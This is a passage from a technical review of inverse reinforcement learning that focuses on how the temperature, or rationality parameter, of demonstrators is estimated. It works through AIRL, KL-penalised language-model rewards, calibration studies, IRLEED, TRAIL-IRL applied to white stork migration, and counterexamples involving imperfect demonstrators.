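A program can also count entropy twice. AIRL's full reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), equals f − ln π, which already includes an entropy term with a weight of 1. Adding another entropy bonus with weight w makes the policy for a single choice proportional to π_D raised to the power 1/(1 + w). The demonstrator's choice probability of 88.1% then becomes 86.0% in the imitator when w = 0.1, and 73.1% when w = 1.

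*Forward and Inverse Reinforcement Learning Sharing Network Weights and Hyperparameters* (Uchibe and Doya, 2021) presents a method called entropy-regularised imitation learning, which uses two classifiers. One compares the states that the demonstrator and the policy visit. The other compares whole steps (state, action and next state), and its formula contains the same entropy settings as the policy's objective. The method learned from fewer interactions than its baselines on simulated robots and a robotic arm. Sharing the entropy settings removes one possible inconsistency, but someone still has to choose their values.

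A consistent formula may not be enough in practice either. Orsini and colleagues found that including π in the classifier, as AIRL does, significantly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic learns from data that earlier versions of the policy generated, while the π in the formula is the current policy.

### Language models and the KL penalty

An entropy bonus is a poor default for language models. A model chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. At α = 0.1, choosing tokens uniformly at random gives an entropy bonus of 1.15 per token, or about 576 over a 500-token answer. Nearly all answers produced this way are gibberish, so the learned reward would have to outweigh that bonus to get readable text.

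The usual replacement is a relative entropy penalty, with a pretrained model as the reference policy π_ref. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy maximises

E[r(x,y)] − α KL(π‖π_ref)

Papers on language models often write β for this coefficient. Expanding the KL divergence gives

−α KL(π‖π_ref) = αH(π) + α E[ln π_ref(y|x)]

The KL penalty keeps the entropy term and adds a second one, which acts like a reward for text that has high probability under the pretrained model. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/α), so gibberish stays improbable unless its reward is much higher than that of other text.

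For inverse reinforcement learning, we can turn this formula round:

r(x,y) = α ln(π_D(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

The inferred reward therefore measures how the demonstrators differ from the pretrained model. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the pretrained model gives the first one 10% of the time while the demonstrators give it 60% of the time. The inferred reward for the first answer is 2.6α higher than for the second, compared with 0.4α higher under plain entropy. If the demonstrators also gave the first answer 10% of the time, the two inferred rewards would be equal under the KL version, because the demonstrators' behaviour would match the pretrained model's.

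The ambiguity of scale remains. If the reward can be any size, the model can reproduce the 60% at every α, and the fitted model is the same as one trained directly to copy the demonstrators' answers. α matters once something limits the reward, such as a penalty or a small network. If the reward gap can't exceed 1, the model can reach 60% only when α is at most 0.38. It gives the first answer 23% of the time at α = 1 and 11% of the time at α = 10, close to the pretrained model's 10%.

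The coefficient also matters when someone reuses the reward to train another model. With half the original α, the new model gives the first answer 95% of the time, compared with 60% for the demonstrators. With double the original, it gives that answer 29% of the time.

The penalty also grows with the length of the answers. The divergence between two models' answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A model that diverges from the pretrained one by 0.01 per token accumulates a divergence of 5 over 500 tokens and 10 over 1,000. If the reward comes once, at the end of the answer, the same α restrains the model twice as much on the longer answers.

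## Estimating one demonstrator's temperature

Researchers in deep imitation learning mostly pick whichever α makes training work well. If α is meant to describe how reliably a particular person acts, we have to estimate it from that person's behaviour. From behaviour alone we can infer only the ratio of the reward to α, so the simplest approach is to ask the person to pursue a reward we already know. Most researchers who do this estimate β = 1/α.

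### Calibration against a known reward

Suppose the better of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, and a person picks it 88 times in 100. Under the softmax, the log-odds of picking it are β times the gap in reward. The maximum likelihood estimate and its standard error are therefore:

- β = ln(88/12) = 1.99
- standard error = 1/√(100 × 0.88 × 0.12) = 0.31

A 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.6, and halving its width would take 400 choices. The gap matters as much as the number of choices. If someone with β = 2 makes 100 choices with a gap of 0.1, the standard error is about 2, because the person picks almost at random. With a gap of 5, there is a 99.5% chance that the person makes no mistakes, in which case the best-fitting β is infinite. The most informative gap for this person is about 1.2, where they pick the better option 92% of the time.

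In a longer task, the value of an action depends on what the person will do later, which also depends on β. We therefore try a value of β, solve the soft Bellman equations for the known reward, and compute the likelihood of the recorded actions. The search is over a single number, and the likelihood has only one peak if the recorded outcomes follow the transition probabilities. As before, the slope of the likelihood in β is the demonstrator's return minus the model's, so we raise β if the demonstrator's return is higher and lower it if the model's is.

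Suppose we know that the commuter's rewards are 2 for the park and −1 for each street. She heads for the park on half the mornings, which gives a return of 0.18.

| β tried | Mornings heading for the park | Model's return | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.3% | 0.86 | Lower β |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 0.39 | Lower β |
| 0.25 | 46.2% | 0.10 | Raise β |
| 0.375 | 52.9% | 0.24 | Lower β |

The search gives β = 0.32, which is equivalent to the α of 3.1 we found earlier. With only ten recorded mornings, the standard error would be 0.29, so we could barely tell her from someone who chooses at random.

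### Does a fitted β improve the learned reward?

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this with three kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, the person steers through the task; in a comparison, they pick the better of two trajectories; and in an emergency stop, they choose when to halt a robot's planned trajectory. All three are softmax choices from a set of options, so each can have its own β.

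The simulations used a 10 by 10 grid of coloured squares with a goal in one corner. A simulated person gave five responses for each of four known rewards, and the program fitted β to these responses. The person then gave five responses for an unknown reward, which the program used to weigh 1,000 candidate rewards. Every reward was a vector of four colour weights with length 1, because a β fitted on one reward would not apply to another if their lengths differed.

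The fitted values of β were off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average. Ghosal and colleagues scored the learned rewards by regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that a program loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. When the simulated person was much less reliable than β = 1, the fitted β gave far lower regret than a default of 1 and did about as well as the true β. When the person was more reliable than β = 1, the default and the fitted β gave similar regret, but the default produced less accurate reward weights.

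Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it because mistakes then count as too much evidence about the reward. Suppose a person picks an option worth 1 less than the only alternative. Under the true reward, the probability of that choice is 27% at β = 1 but 0.005% at β = 10. At β = 10, one such mistake practically rules out the true reward.

Ghosal and colleagues also argue that underestimating β is harmless when the person is perfect, because the true reward then has the highest likelihood at any β. Their proof leaves out the softmax denominator, and the claim is false in general. Suppose option A beats option B by 1 on one feature and ties on another. True weights of 0.6 and 0.8 give A a reward advantage of 0.6, while weights of 1 and 0, which have the same length, give it an advantage of 1. At β = 1, the probability of choosing A is 65% under the true weights and 73% under the false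 ones. Underestimating β worked well in the simulations, but it is not guaranteed to be harmless.

People also make systematic errors, so Ghosal and colleagues simulated three biases. Myopic people discounted the future too heavily, people with an extremal bias cared mostly about the most intense moments, and optimists or pessimists misjudged the chances of good outcomes. The simulated β was always 1, so the default had the right amount of noise. Fitting β still gave better results for myopia and the extremal bias, because part of the bias could be modeled as extra noise. With both of these biases at once, regret was 0.37 under the default and 0.11 under the fitted β, compared with 0.05 for a program given the exact biases. The standard errors were around 0.1.

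The fitted β did not help with optimistic demonstrators. Their best-fitting β varied more from one reward to another, so a calibrated value was less likely to suit a new reward. A stable β was not sufficient either, because under very strong myopia (a discount factor of 0.1) the best β hardly varied but all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well. On myopic demonstrations, a default of 0.5 came closer than 1 to matching the fitted β, and a default of 5 did even worse than 1, as expected.

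A program that chooses its own questions also needs β to judge which kind of feedback will be most informative. Comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were equally unreliable at everything, but less informative when people were very reliable. In one simulation, where β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, a default of 1 made the program underrate comparisons, so the correct β mattered a great deal for choosing questions. In another, a default of 10 made the program overrate every kind of feedback, and the β used to interpret the answers became more important.

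Ghosal and colleagues then recruited seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. To make the demonstrations hard, they had the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person did not press a key. For each reward in turn, the program fitted β to the other four and treated that one as unknown. The fitted β worked better than a default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the program chose its questions (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes.

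Each person contributed five of the 35 trials, so if the tests treat the trials as independent, the p-values overstate the evidence. The study was also an easy case for calibration, since people used the same controls for similar rewards in a single session. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that in other settings it may be hard to get someone to pursue a reward a researcher has chosen.

### Estimating the reward and α together

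If there is no known reward, a designer can fix β in advance, but the wrong value can bias the learned reward, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns. Another option is to put a prior on both unknowns. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, do this with the soft-optimal policy:

P(θ, α | data) ∝ P(data | θ, α) P(θ, α)

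One version of their method scores every pair of θ and α on a short list. The other explores a grid of values with a sampler:

1. Start with a random θ and α, and solve the soft Bellman equations.
2. Pick a neighbouring θ and α at random, and solve the equations again.
3. Divide the posterior probability of the new pair by that of the current pair.
4. Move to the new pair if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
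5. Repeat up to 1,000 times and average the values along the way.

The likelihood depends only on u = θ/α, so only the prior can separate θ from α. Suppose the prior is uniform over k reward weights, each between 0 and some limit. Changing variables from (θ, α) to (u, α) multiplies the posterior density by α^k. For any given u, the posterior for α is therefore proportional to α^k times the prior for α, up to the point where the largest weight reaches its limit. More demonstrations can make the estimate of u more precise, but they cannot change the distribution of α given u.

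Suppose the demonstrator who picks the better of two actions 88.1% of the time has a record long enough to establish that the reward gap is exactly 2α. The table gives the average α under two priors that both run from 0.01 to 10.

| Highest reward gap allowed | Uniform prior on α | Normal prior on α, mean 5.005 and standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 4.02 |

For the same record, raising the limit on the reward tenfold raises the estimate about tenfold. The shape of the prior on α matters much less here. The number of features also matters, since under the uniform prior the average rises from two thirds of the highest possible α with one feature weight to six sevenths with five.

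In the simulations of Carreno-Medrano and colleagues, the true reward weights were positive and added up to 1, which suited their priors on the reward. Their sampler used the normal prior in the table, although they drew the true values of α uniformly from 0.01 to 5. The sampler's errors tended to grow with α (correlation 0.32), so its estimates responded to the demonstrations. A program that ignored the data and always returned 5 would make its largest errors at the smallest α.

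In the simulated task, people steered a robot across a map with preferred roads, restricted areas and other zones. The short-list version ran 300 times with 20 demonstrations each. Estimating θ and α jointly gave regret about a hundred times lower than assuming a wrong α. The setup favoured the joint method, because the assumed α always came from the wrong expertise group and the list always contained the true pair. When Carreno-Medrano and colleagues left the true pair off the list, the average error in α tripled and regret was about six times as high.

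The sampler does not need the true pair on a list. With 40 demonstrations, the short-list method's average error in α was about 1.5 times the sampler's and its regret about 2.5 times the sampler's, but it ran four times as fast. With 20 demonstrations, the short-list method had difficulty distinguishing an α of 5 from an α of 10. If two actions differ in value by 1, the demonstrator chooses the better one with probability 55.0% when α is 5 and 52.5% when α is 10. It would take about 1,600 such choices for this difference to reach two standard errors.

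Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also applied the short list to six real people who had each steered a simulated robot through a warehouse once. They considered 19 sets of weights and five values of α. The estimates of α were about 0.3 for three people and between 0.87 and 1.0 for the other three. Five of the six were within 0.02 of 0.3 or 1, both of which were on the list, so the estimates are better read as a rough grouping than as measurements.

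User 07's route was almost as short as user 02's, with the same number of moves against the preferred direction, but the estimates of α were 0.87 and 0.30. The posterior for user 07 had two peaks, one for a skilled driver who did not care about the preferred roads and one for an unskilled driver who did not care about the restricted areas. Averaging the two hides the disagreement, and nobody knew the person's true preferences.

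### When reliability varies from state to state

A taxi driver may choose carefully in some parts of a city and almost at random in others. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace α with a function α(s) that depends on features of the state, which leaves the form of the soft Bellman equations unchanged. They first fit the reward alone, then use it as the starting point for fitting the reward and α(s) together by maximum likelihood.

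This makes the ambiguity of scale worse. For any policy π, any positive function α(s) and any list of state values v, the reward

r(s,a) = α(s) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

makes π optimal. The proof is the same substitution as for Cao and colleagues' formula. If the reward can take any form, the data therefore tell us nothing about α(s).

Shared features can help, just as a shared reward does with several demonstrators. Suppose that at each of two junctions one road is a minute faster than the other, but a driver picks the faster road less often at the second junction. If a minute is worth the same everywhere, α must be larger at the second junction. But a single α can explain the driver's choices at both junctions if a minute can be worth less at the second.

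Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, points out a similar redundancy in a model of whole trajectories and suggests using data from several people who share the same reward. Lerner recovered the settings of simulated agents on a small grid but did not run the planned tests with human data.

Bui and colleagues tested their model on 1,832 taxi trips in Borlänge, Sweden, using 80% of them for training.

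| Measure | One α | α(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of test trips | −566.4 | −523.4 |
| Average match with the real route | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Trips at least 90% matched | 63.5% | 67.1% |

The likelihood gain is equivalent to about 12% more probability for a typical test trip. This suggests that the extra flexibility helps prediction, but the gain could reflect changes in reliability, changes in what drivers value, or both. On a simulated grid with randomly placed objects, the weighted version did clearly better with 16 or fewer demonstrations and only slightly better with more.

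In the adversarial version, Bui and colleagues multiply π(a|s) in AIRL's classifier by exp(α(s)). This gives the policy a reward of f − α(s) − ln π(a|s), which penalises states where α(s) is large and leaves the entropy weight at 1. They say the reward is f − α(s) ln π(a|s), but that would require raising π(a|s) to the power α(s). In one test, the average score of a four-legged robot with two disabled legs rose from 112 to 298. If the code used the printed formula, this improvement is not evidence for a state-dependent entropy weight.

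Reliability can also differ between features. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β, which is low if the demonstrator was not paying attention to that feature. The likelihood contains only the product of each β and its reward weight, so to separate the two, the method compares ordinary demonstrations with ones in which the person is told to pay attention to particular features. It assumes the reward is the same in both. The researchers tuned the low and high values of β on simulated feedback.

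### Updating β while a person moves

A robot that moves among people has to detect within seconds when its predictions of their movements become inaccurate. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), the robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β. After each step a person takes, it multiplies the probability of each β by the likelihood of that step under that β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. It predicts the person's path by averaging the predictions for each β, weighted by these probabilities.

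Suppose β is either 0.05 or 10, with equal probability, and a person can walk straight to a goal or take a detour that costs 0.5 more. The probability of taking the detour is 0.7% at β = 10 and 49% at β = 0.05. Observing one step along the detour lowers the probability of the high β from 50% to 1.3%. It then takes 11 direct steps to raise it to 95%, because people with a low β also walk straight about half the time.

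The robot must not become too certain, though. After 30 direct steps, the demonstrator would have to take five detour steps to bring the probability of the high β below one half. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities move back towards equality. If the robot mixes in 5% of the original belief before each step, the probability of the high β levels off at about 97%, and one detour step lowers it to about 20%.

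They call β "model confidence" and do not treat it as a measure of rationality. Someone who walks around spilt coffee is behaving sensibly, but if the robot cannot see the coffee, the detour lowers its estimate of β. A low estimate can therefore mean that the reward is missing a feature. This helps a robot decide when to keep its distance, but it makes β a poor measure of the person's skill.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them beside a simulated quadcopter. They compared the changing β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10.

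- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions were about equally safe and efficient.
- When people avoided a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the robot with a changing β kept further away than either of the others and also reached its goal sooner.
- When people walked to two known goals and then an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the robot with a changing β was several seconds faster.

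The fixed values were at opposite extremes, so the experiment does not show how much better a changing β is than a sensible fixed one. The human movements were replayed, so the people could not react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues flew a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration.

They also describe a joint belief over β and the person's goal. If the person turns towards another known goal, the robot can revise its belief about the destination and keep its estimate of β high. If no known goal explains the turn, the estimate of β falls.

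*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) computes the shortest time in which such a robot can detect that its model is wrong, meaning that its belief in a low β reaches 90%. It finds that detection is harder when the robot starts out optimistic. In our example, detection takes one detour step if the robot initially gives the high β a probability of 50%, and three if it starts at 99.9%. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) pulls the belief back towards its initial value at each step and uses the result to update a robot's safety guarantees as it moves.

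Earlier systems were also slow because they calculated a probability for every place a person might be. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) instead draws many pairs of β and goal from the current belief and simulates a walk for each pair in parallel on a graphics processor. The values of β are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5. The predictions update 125 times a second, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor, and a real robot used them to move among several people. The belief about β and the goal stays fixed within each forecast, so the robot accounts for a person changing their mind only after it observes the change.

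## Several demonstrators with different temperatures

As we saw earlier, people who pursue the same reward also share its scale, so their choices determine the ratio of their temperatures.

Suppose Ana and Ben repeatedly choose between the same two actions. Ana picks the better one 88.1% of the time, and Ben picks it 62.2% of the time, so their log-odds of picking it are 2 and 0.5. Each person's log-odds equal their β times the shared reward gap, so Ana's β is four times Ben's whatever the gap is. Each additional person adds one unknown β and at least one new equation, so only the common scale of the βs remains undetermined.

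The ratio can still be hard to estimate. With 100 choices from each person, its 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 9.5. Most of the uncertainty comes from Ben, whose log-odds are close to zero.

With only two actions, we can't test from the data whether Ana and Ben share a reward, because any two people who both pick the same action more than half the time would fit. With k features, each person's behaviour gives a list of k numbers, u = βθ, and sharing a reward requires the lists to be proportional. If Ana's list is (2, 1), a shared reward fits if Ben's is (0.5, 0.25) but not if it is (0.5, −0.25), whatever their temperatures.

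In longer tasks, adding demonstrators with other temperatures doesn't remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, because shaping leaves the policy unchanged at every temperature. We can still learn the ratio of temperatures, since the convention of Zhu and colleagues removes the shaping terms.

### A shared reward with personal biases

People doing the same task may want slightly different things. Beliaev and Pedarsani allow for this in IRLEED, short for inverse reinforcement learning by estimating expertise of demonstrators. Each demonstrator i has a personal bias b_i as well as a β_i, and follows the soft-optimal policy π_i for the reward weights θ + b_i. The program knows who produced each trajectory and fits all the parameters by maximum likelihood. If μ_i is the demonstrator's recorded feature expectations, the slopes of the log-likelihood are:

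- for the shared weights θ: Σ_i β_i (μ_i − μ(π_i))
- for the bias b_i: β_i (μ_i − μ(π_i))
- for β_i: (θ + b_i) · (μ_i − μ(π_i))

The update to the shared weights θ combines all the demonstrators' feature gaps, each weighted by that demonstrator's β_i, so a gap in Ana's features counts four times as much as an equal gap in Ben's. The update to each bias b_i uses only that demonstrator's gap, as in the ordinary algorithm. The update to β_i compares returns as it does for a single demonstrator, but under the personal reward θ + b_i.

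Setting every bias to zero and every β to 1 recovers ordinary maximum causal entropy. Beliaev and Pedarsani show that pooling everyone's data this way produces a policy whose return is only the demonstrators' average. For Ana and Ben, the pooled policy would pick the better action 75.2% of the time.

### Telling a bias from a temperature

Demonstrator i's behaviour depends only on the product u_i = β_i(θ + b_i). So for any shared weights and any positive β_i, a bias of u_i/β_i − θ reproduces the behaviour exactly. All of these explanations fit Ana and Ben equally well:

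| Shared reward gap | β for Ana and Ben | Bias in the gap for Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| 1.25 | 1 and 1 | 0.75 and −0.75 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 1.5 |

In the last row, the shared reward prefers the worse action. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that other values of θ maximise the likelihood as well as the true one, and that a shared reward of zero could fit. The neural-network version of IRLEED adds a penalty on the squared size of the biases. For Ana and Ben, this penalty selects the top row, which needs no biases. Using it amounts to assuming that people differ more in reliability than in what they want, an assumption that the choices themselves do not support.

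The penalty can produce wrong estimates of reliability when there are several features. Suppose θ is (1, 0) and a demonstrator's behaviour gives u = (1, 1). Perhaps this person has a β of 1 and puts an extra weight of 1 on the second feature. But the penalty is lower for a β of 2 with a bias of (−0.5, 0.5), because the squares of the bias terms then add up to 0.5 instead of 1. If the first explanation is true, the program will rate the person as twice as reliable as they are. A bias that all the demonstrators share is even harder to detect, because it becomes part of θ.

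The penalty also doesn't fix the scale. Halving θ and every bias while doubling every β leaves all the policies unchanged but divides the penalty by four. The other penalty in the published objective applies to β times the reward, so it doesn't change. Unless something else fixes the size of θ, the objective keeps improving as the rewards shrink towards zero. The reported β's then depend on how training starts and stops, as they do with a single demonstrator.

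### What IRLEED gained in practice

Beliaev and Pedarsani first tested IRLEED on a simulated grid with a separate reward for each cell. Five demonstrators, generated from IRLEED's own model, each supplied 40 trajectories. Across 121 combinations of noise and bias, with 100 runs of each, IRLEED's policies earned on average 30.3% more reward than those from ordinary maximum entropy IRL. The gain was greatest when demonstrators had large biases and high β's. In one example, the demonstrators' biases led them to one corner too often. The ordinary method inferred too much reward for that corner, and IRLEED removed most of the distortion.

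The experiments compared IRLEED, built on top of IQ-Learn, with plain IQ-Learn in two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Each dataset came from three simulated demonstrators. The table gives the learned policy's return as a multiple of the best demonstrator's.

| Demonstrators | Task | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and biased | Pole | 0.97 | 1.55 |
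| | Lander | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Biased, without noise | Pole | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| | Lander | 0.94 | 1.30 |

With clean demonstrations, the two methods did about equally well on the pole task. The gain was largest with the worst group of demonstrators, the best of whom averaged 260 points on that task, compared with 500 in the clean data.

Another experiment combined demonstrations from a trained program with recordings of skilled people playing two Atari games. Adding the human recordings raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 on Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 on Qbert, while IQ-Learn hardly improved. The people had outscored the program in both games, but their recordings were hard to learn from because the colours and frame rate differed from the simulator's. If IRLEED gave those players a low β, it would reflect the quality of the recordings rather than the players' expertise.

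These results support modelling demonstrators separately, but they provide less evidence about β. No comparison removes only the biases while keeping the fitted β's, and the pattern on the grid suggests that the biases accounted for much of the gain. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the learned rewards only on the grid, and they give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than the ordinary method.

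### Trajectories without names

IRLEED requires knowing who produced each trajectory. Zhu and colleagues drop this requirement in TRAIL-IRL, which sorts anonymous trajectories into K reward classes and H temperature classes. Pairing every reward with every temperature gives K × H cells. Each trajectory belongs to one cell and follows that cell's soft-optimal policy throughout. By the convention described earlier, the rewards average to zero in each state and have a fixed overall size.

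Suppose we don't know which trajectories are Ana's and which are Ben's. We then have three unknowns, the two temperatures and the share of trajectories that are Ana's. If each trajectory contains a single choice, we observe only that 75.2% of choices are right, and one person could produce that figure alone. Trajectories of three choices are enough to find all three unknowns, because the frequencies of zero, one, two and three right choices give us three independent numbers.

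Zhu and colleagues prove a general theorem under these conditions:

- The transition probabilities, discount factor and starting probabilities are known.
- Every state is reachable from every other.
- Rewards are weighted sums of known features, none of which is redundant.
- The K rewards all differ, the H temperatures all differ, and every cell has a positive probability.

If trajectories contain at least 2KH|S| − 1 actions, where |S| is the number of states, their distribution determines every reward, temperature and cell probability, up to the numbering of the classes. It also determines K and H if the trajectories are long enough for the largest number of cells considered. For Ana and Ben, with one state, one reward and two temperatures, the minimum is three actions.

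The proof starts with endless trajectories:

1. The share of time a trajectory spends on each state and action settles to a limit set by its cell's policy.
2. Trajectories with different limits come from different cells, and the proportion with each limit is that cell's probability.
3. Dividing the frequency of each action by the frequency of its state gives the cell's policy.
4. Under the convention, each policy corresponds to one reward and one α. Listing the distinct values gives K and H.

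Zhu and colleagues get a finite length by writing the probability of a trajectory as a product of matrices with KH|S| rows. If two such models agree on all sequences up to a certain length, they must agree on every longer one, because longer sequences eventually stop adding independent conditions. The length in the theorem is sufficient, though shorter trajectories may also suffice.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that KH rewards with a single common temperature cannot reproduce a crossed mixture with several temperatures. That result depends on the convention that all rewards have the same size. If rewards could differ in size, each cell could have its own reward f_k/α_h and a temperature of 1, and the two mixtures would be identical. A difference in temperature in TRAIL-IRL is therefore a difference in the length of the reward vector, with its direction unchanged.

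The ratio of two temperatures within a reward class is therefore meaningful under any convention, but comparisons between classes depend on the convention. Measuring the size of rewards with different weights on the states and actions would rescale each class's temperatures by its own factor, so two classes with the same temperatures might no longer match.

### Fitting the classes

The fitting procedure is a version of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the class of each trajectory and improving the classes:

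1. For each trajectory, multiply each cell's probability by the likelihood of the trajectory in that cell, and rescale the results to add up to one.
2. Set each cell's probability to its average share of the trajectories.
3. Move each reward up the slope of the likelihood, weighting each trajectory by its membership. Restore the reward to unit length, and keep the change only if the fit is no worse.
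4. Try a grid of values for each α, again keeping only changes that do not worsen the fit.
5. Repeat until the values settle.

For example, suppose half the trajectories are Ana's and each contains ten choices. A trajectory with nine correct choices has an 88% probability of being Ana's, and one with seven has a 26% probability. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the procedure can stop at a local maximum, so Zhu and colleagues run it from many starting points.

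They choose K and H by the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2 ln L + d ln n

L is the likelihood, n is the number of trajectories and d is the number of free parameters. A lower score is better, so an extra class must improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for its added parameters. With p features, d is K(p − 1) + H + KH − 1.

In simulations on a grid of 80 cells, the program fitted 300 trajectories generated from the model. Every simulation used two reward classes and temperatures evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1.5. The table shows how well the program then sorted new trajectories into the right cells, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

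| Actions per trajectory | Two temperatures | Three temperatures | Four temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

Collecting more short trajectories improves the reward estimates but hardly improves the sorting. With two temperatures and ten actions per trajectory, going from 50 trajectories to 300 cut the reward error from 0.28 to 0.12, but the sorting score only rose from 0.32 to 0.34. Longer trajectories usually improved both. With three rewards and two temperatures, however, the average reward error rose from 0.07 at 100 actions to 0.16 at 1,000, probably because some fits stopped at local maxima.

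Zhu and colleagues compared TRAIL-IRL with a mixture that has the same number of cells but one common temperature. With two rewards, two temperatures and 1,000 actions per trajectory, the sorting score was 0.97 for TRAIL-IRL and 0.50 for the mixture. TRAIL-IRL improved the log loss of 2.17 by only about 0.002 per action, but this makes a whole trajectory roughly nine times as probable under TRAIL-IRL as under the mixture. BIC picked the correct numbers of both classes in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, also with 1,000 actions per trajectory.

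### White storks

Zhu and colleagues then applied the method to the autumn movements of 79 white storks tagged in south-western Germany. Some birds were tracked in several years, giving 140 yearly tracks with one position a day from August to October. They divided the migration corridor into 7,893 square cells, each 20 km across, and gave the birds nine actions: staying put or moving in one of eight directions. The reward had five features: the two expected coordinates of the next day's position, the expected squares of those coordinates, and an indicator for staying.

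BIC was lowest with four reward classes and three temperatures, at α = 0.54, 0.80 and 1.05. The table counts the tracks by their most probable cell.

| Reward class | Low α | Medium α | High α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight southwest | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| Southwest with more stops | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Staying in the north | 7 | 44 | 15 |
| Flying further south | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The reward classes are biologically plausible. Birds in the direct southwestern class averaged 0.17 years old and covered about 46 km a day, while those that stayed in the north averaged 2.4 years old. The probability of belonging to the northern class rose by 10.8 percentage points with each extra year of age. Zhu and colleagues suggest that older birds may compete better for local food, which would let them stay.

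The exact number of classes is less well supported. Three reward classes with three temperatures had a BIC only 1.75 higher, which corresponds to odds of about 2.4 to 1 against it. For 12 cells and 7,893 states, the theorem's sufficient length is 189,431 daily moves, but no track has more than 91. The theorem also requires every cell to have a positive probability, and three of the 12 are practically empty. In the simulations, 100 actions were not enough to sort trajectories reliably, even with four or six cells on a much smaller grid.

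The evidence that some tracks are more irregular than others is stronger. Models with several temperatures had a much lower BIC than models with one, for every number of reward classes tried. With four reward classes, the BIC was 198 lower with three temperatures than with one.

This irregularity may not be randomness, because the birds at higher temperatures also stayed put less. In the northern class, the share of days without a move fell from 93% at the low temperature to 81% and then 66% at the higher ones. A softmax predicts such a fall if all these birds value staying equally, because more randomness spreads their choices over the other eight actions. But the same fall would occur if some birds valued staying less. BIC's penalty favors explaining the difference by temperature, because adding a temperature to a model with four rewards and three temperatures adds five parameters, while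 adding a reward adds seven.

The birds' positions along the route are another reason. Birds with higher temperatures tended to fly further ahead of the others in their reward class. The difference between the lowest and highest temperatures corresponded to about a quarter of the distance from last place to first in the ranking. Zhu and colleagues connect this with a study by Flack and colleagues of a flock of 27 young storks, in which the birds in front circled more irregularly. Flack and colleagues interpreted this as a search for rising air. If the same search explains the daily tracks, the leaders were pursuing a goal that the five features leave out, like the walkers who avoided a coffee spill that the robot could not see. The comparison is loose, though, because circling takes place within a single patch of rising air and the model uses only one position a day.

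Zhu and colleagues list weather, habitat and interactions between birds as future additions. If adding wind and food brought the three temperatures closer together, the differences between them would at least partly reflect preferences that the current features miss. For now, α is best read as a measure of how irregular a track looks given five features. Even that reading is weak for the class that flew furthest south, because all six tracks have the same temperature, so there is no variation in α to compare within the class.

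### When every demonstrator is imperfect

Some researchers set each demonstrator's β in advance from what they know of that demonstrator's skill. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that this can produce a badly wrong reward even when one demonstrator is nearly perfect.

Their counterexample has one state and two actions, of which the first is truly better. A good demonstrator picks it with probability 1 − δ, and m bad demonstrators always pick the other one. The rewards are non-negative and add up to one, so the gap between them, Δ, lies between −1 and 1. With fixed values β_g and β_b for the good and bad demonstrators, the log-likelihood is

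(1 − δ) ln σ(β_gΔ) + δ ln σ(−β_gΔ) + m ln σ(−β_bΔ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The slope at Δ = 0 is negative if m exceeds (1 − 2δ)β_g/β_b, and the best-fitting reward then prefers the wrong action. Take δ = 0.1 and give the good demonstrator four times the β of the others, at 2 and 0.5. Four bad demonstrators are enough to reverse the preference. With nine, the learned gap reaches its limit of −1. For any fixed positive β's, some number of bad demonstrators has this effect.

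The example depends on people whose behavior the softmax can't describe. At any positive β, a demonstrator with the true reward picks the better action more than half the time, so someone who always picks the worse one is making a systematic mistake. Such mistakes are realistic, because a person who doesn't know about a shortcut will miss it every time.

Kim and colleagues propose to replace each temperature with a limit ε_k on how far demonstrator k falls short of the best possible return. They keep every reward r that satisfies

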